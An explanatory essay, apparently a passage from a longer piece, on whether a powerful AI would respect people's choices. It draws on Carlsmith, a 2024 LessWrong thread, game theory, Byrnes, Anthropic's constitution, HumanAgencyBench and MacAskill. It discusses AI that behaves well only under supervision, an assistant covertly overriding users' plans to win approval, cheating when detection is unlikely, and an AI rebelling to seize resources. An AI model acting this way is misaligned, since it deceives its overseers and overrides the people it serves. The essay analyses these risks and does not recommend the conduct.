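
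Carlsmith thinks one element of respecting other people's choices is giving some direct weight to what they want. If you woke up among aliens who didn't want you to kill them, their wish alone would be a reason not to. But a reason can be outweighed, and the hunter's friend might give the hunter's wish some weight and then decide that the rocks matter more. Carlsmith adds a second element, boundaries. People divide the world into areas that belong to different people, including their bodies, homes and property. A "meddling preference" is a preference about what someone else does in his own area, and a liberal may have such preferences but doesn't enforce them.

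In Carlsmith's main example, some people who love paperclips obey the law, treat their neighbours well and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste of a garage, but they have no business stopping it. Carlsmith then imagines that the paperclip lovers grow richer and more numerous by fair means, until most of the universe's resources go into paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder or theft, as long as everyone else keeps ample and secure property of their own.

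This comes closer to respect for autonomy than anything in the exchange between Christiano and Soares, because a person gets to decide what happens within his own area, even if he decides badly. The backyard image doesn't fit every case. Carlsmith accepts that nobody may torture a child, even in his own living room, that people disagree about what belongs to whom, and that national borders don't excuse genocide.

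Carlsmith grants that Yudkowsky may be right about how peculiar this ethic is to humans, and he doesn't claim that other minds would arrive at it. Carlsmith says that in Yudkowsky's world, only hard power and ethics can make a boundary hold, and a superintelligent AI would have all the power and no ethics. He also gives the bargaining account some support. He thinks we came to value tolerance for itself partly because tolerant societies attract people and waste less on conflict. He writes that our hearts "have, in fact, been shaped by power". He leaves open whether tolerance will stay useful to the most powerful.

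### People who could push back on their helpers

Contributors to LessWrong collected the arguments on both sides in a 2024 thread. One applied the bargaining account to kindness itself. The contributor argued that a person from the Stone Age or the Middle Ages who suddenly gained unlimited power would probably make life miserable for those he loved, because he wouldn't know how to care for them well. On this account, people today care for one another better because generations of victims complained about bad care and could make their carers change. The contributor concluded that an AI would end up caring about people as people care about animals or cultures, because nobody can push back on its values as precisely.

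This could explain something the empathy account left open. Caring about other people gives no reason to defer to them, but someone who cares and meets enough resistance may learn that people want to run their own lives. The history of Aboriginal child removal fits this explanation. But the contributor's medieval tyrant is imaginary, and some medieval parents presumably cared for their children very well without much philosophy.

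Others in the thread thought that competition would remove any kindness AIs began with. If AIs build further AIs, and those best at seizing resources multiply fastest, then even slight concern for humans is a handicap that accumulates. Suppose two kinds of AI both grow, but the kinder one grows 1% more slowly in each generation. After 500 generations, the ratio of kinder AIs to the others will have fallen to 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its starting value, which is less than 1%. The contributor who raised this problem thought that very capable AIs might agree to stop competing. They would have to do so before the kinder ones had dwindled.

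This doesn't contradict Christiano's claim that selection has almost no effect on tiny amounts of kindness. A mind that gives a trillionth of its resources to people is hardly slower than one that gives nothing. One contributor thought kindness would slow an AI much more, because the AI would have to take people into account in all its planning and could no longer use certain simplifications. If so, Christiano's argument from small amounts would fail.

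### The strong agent that fears a stronger one

An AI with nothing to fear from people might still fear something else. In one version of this argument, a civilization meets a weaker one and can treat it considerately or selfishly:

| The stronger civilization acts | Stronger one gets | Weaker one gets |
|---|---|---|
| Considerately | 2 | 2 |
| Selfishly | 3 | 0 |

Selfishness brings a civilization more at first, because the weaker one can't retaliate, but an even stronger civilization may turn up later, and then another. Suppose they all treat a weaker civilization at least as well as that civilization treated those weaker than itself. Let p be the chance that a stronger one arrives. A considerate civilization gets 2 now and expects another 2p later, while a selfish one gets 3 now and nothing later. Consideration is better when 2 + 2p > 3, that is, when p is above 1/2.

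If the AI gives up less by being considerate, p can be much smaller. An AI that controlled a galaxy might give up very little by leaving people one planet. If being considerate gets it 2.9 instead of 2, a p of just over 0.05 is enough. The reasoning resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the AI really doesn't know whether it is the strongest.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on civilizations following the rule. If every other civilization behaves selfishly whatever the others have done, a considerate one gives up 1 and gains nothing, so universal selfishness is also stable. According to the argument, agents should move to the better equilibrium once enough of them follow the rule, but an AI that had never met another powerful agent would have no evidence that any did. The stronger civilization would also need to find out how the weaker one had behaved. And an AI that was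 sure it had no superior would have no reason to follow the rule.

Some people extend the argument to distant aliens who might reward an AI for sparing us. Critics reply that the reward has to come out of someone's resources, and that aliens may care about many other things and not about us in particular. Christiano set such deals aside because they aren't kindness. An AI that spared people for a reward would treat them the way people treat creatures that have some power.

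The argument also leaves "good treatment" undefined. The payoffs measure how well the weaker civilization does. An AI that managed people's lives for their own good could therefore expect a successor with the same idea of good treatment to judge that it had treated them well, but it would have to fear a successor that cared about people's choices.

### What could stand in for needing people

Today's AI systems depend on people, and Christiano thought several features of their training could make them kind, as ancestral life did for humans. Developers train language models to imitate text by people, many of whom are kind, and then reward the models for answers that people approve of. Being kind to people is a very good strategy in this setting, and Christiano thought this was at least as likely to produce real kindness as anything in human evolution.

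Human text contains respect for autonomy too. It is full of friends who argue and then give way, and people who complain about being managed. But it also contains tyrants, busybodies and loving parents who arrange marriages. One contributor to the 2024 thread pointed out that a system that can imitate any human can imitate Stalin as well as Buddha. A system that learns the idea of respect from text may not act on it once it has power.

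Approval is a less direct substitute. Reciprocity favours pleasing a partner, which isn't the same as letting him decide. Suppose people approve of 80% of an assistant's answers when it follows their instructions exactly, and 90% when it improves on their plans without telling them. Training on approval then favours the undisclosed improvements. It would favour deference only if people noticed and minded that the assistant had overruled them.

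Dependence during training also differs from dependence among equals. The hunter's friend holds back because the hunter can leave, but the friend can leave too. A system in training can't leave, and its developers can change its mind directly. Its position is something like that of Hume's creatures, which have to obey. A system that learned only to obey whoever could alter it would not have learned to respect people who can't.

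A clever system might also have less need to be sincere. In the example of Bob and Ann, Bob had reason to become as sincere as Ann because he might misjudge who was watching. If he gains 1 each time he cheats unnoticed and loses 99 each time he is caught, cheating is worthwhile only if he is caught less than 1% of the time. People seldom judge that well, but a system that did would have no reason to become sincere. This is a more exact form of the point about cleverness that Christiano found persuasive.

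Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the human brain, doubts that being around others is enough to make a mind kind. He thinks that drives towards kindness have to be in the reward function, the part of a learning system that marks outcomes as good or bad for it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, wouldn't have learned kindness even if its designers had put other agents in its training. People grow up around pocket calculators, learn to use them and repair them when they break, but don't feel deeply connected to them.

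Developers might find a reward function that includes social drives through a search that resembles evolution, but Byrnes would bet against it. He takes more seriously the idea of deliberately giving AIs social and moral drives, human-like in some respects, and accepting whatever those AIs come to want. He doesn't think it is enough that unkindness is usually bad for the person who is unkind. His argument applies better to systems that learn mainly from rewards than to language models, which first learn to predict what people write. It also leaves the problem of the concerned friend, because human social drives made people want to protect one another as well as to be left alone. Designers would have to choose how strong to make each drive.

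Developers can also write the rule down. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, the model should weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally favour his autonomy. This covers the hunter almost exactly. Training can reward a model for following the rule without any ancestral history of retaliation by neighbours. But Anthropic chose the rule and can change it, and Soares's question about reflection is whether a system would keep such a rule after becoming independent.

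### Why good conduct now settles little

HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests that Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, measures whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. It uses language models to write requests from imaginary users and to grade the assistants' answers. It covers six tendencies, including whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user and whether it avoids trying to change the user's values. The assistants' support was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values, so an AI, like a person, can respect people's choices in some ways and not in others. More capable models weren't consistently better. Companies have since replaced many of the models, and the benchmark tests only answers to requests, so it doesn't show how a system would act if it had power over someone.

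Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even excellent behaviour would be weak evidence of an AI's aims. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they write that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. It may have quite different aims that happen to produce humane behaviour in training, where it has few options. An assistant that can only give advice has no power to override people's choices, so its restraint doesn't show that it would respect those choices if it had that power.

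Passing a test is strong evidence that a system respects people's choices only if a system that merely behaves well under supervision would often fail it. Suppose the first kind of system passes a test 95% of the time and the second kind passes 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of real respect by 95/90, or about 1.06, and ten passes in independent tests multiply them by only 1.7. If the second kind passed 30% of the time, because it had a chance to overrule someone and thought nobody would know, one pass would multiply the odds by more than 3. Failures are informative in either case, since a system that overrules people under supervision probably won't stop when supervision ends.

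So a good test would let a system watch someone about to make what it considers a mistake, and give it a way to prevent it without being observed. The experiments on people also lacked such a test. Researchers could do it more easily with AI, because they can run one system thousands of times in a simulated camp. But a capable system may recognise a simulation, and a simulation can't reproduce the most important condition, that the system really has no further use for people. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn, in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, that an AI might start with some kindness and lose it as it grows cleverer and changes itself, which a test of today's system wouldn't detect.

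None of this suggests that an independent AI would override people's choices. An AI's behaviour under supervision is weak evidence either way, and those who expect disaster have also never observed an independent system.

One response is to ensure that AI systems still gain by dealing with people. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes training them to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Suppose a system could either accept a guaranteed wage of 15 units of resources or try to seize 100, with a 60% chance of success and nothing if it failed. If it values every unit equally, rebellion is worth 60 to it, more than the wage. If it has no use for more than 20 units, rebellion is worth only 0.6 × 20, or 12, so it takes the wage.

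Even then, the AI does better by rebelling if its chance of success rises above 75%, so the arrangement weakens as the system grows stronger, like the other bargains between unequal parties. Someone would also have to be able to enforce the contracts against the AI. And a contract about work and wages would not cover the hunter's spear unless people had thought to include their own decisions in the terms.
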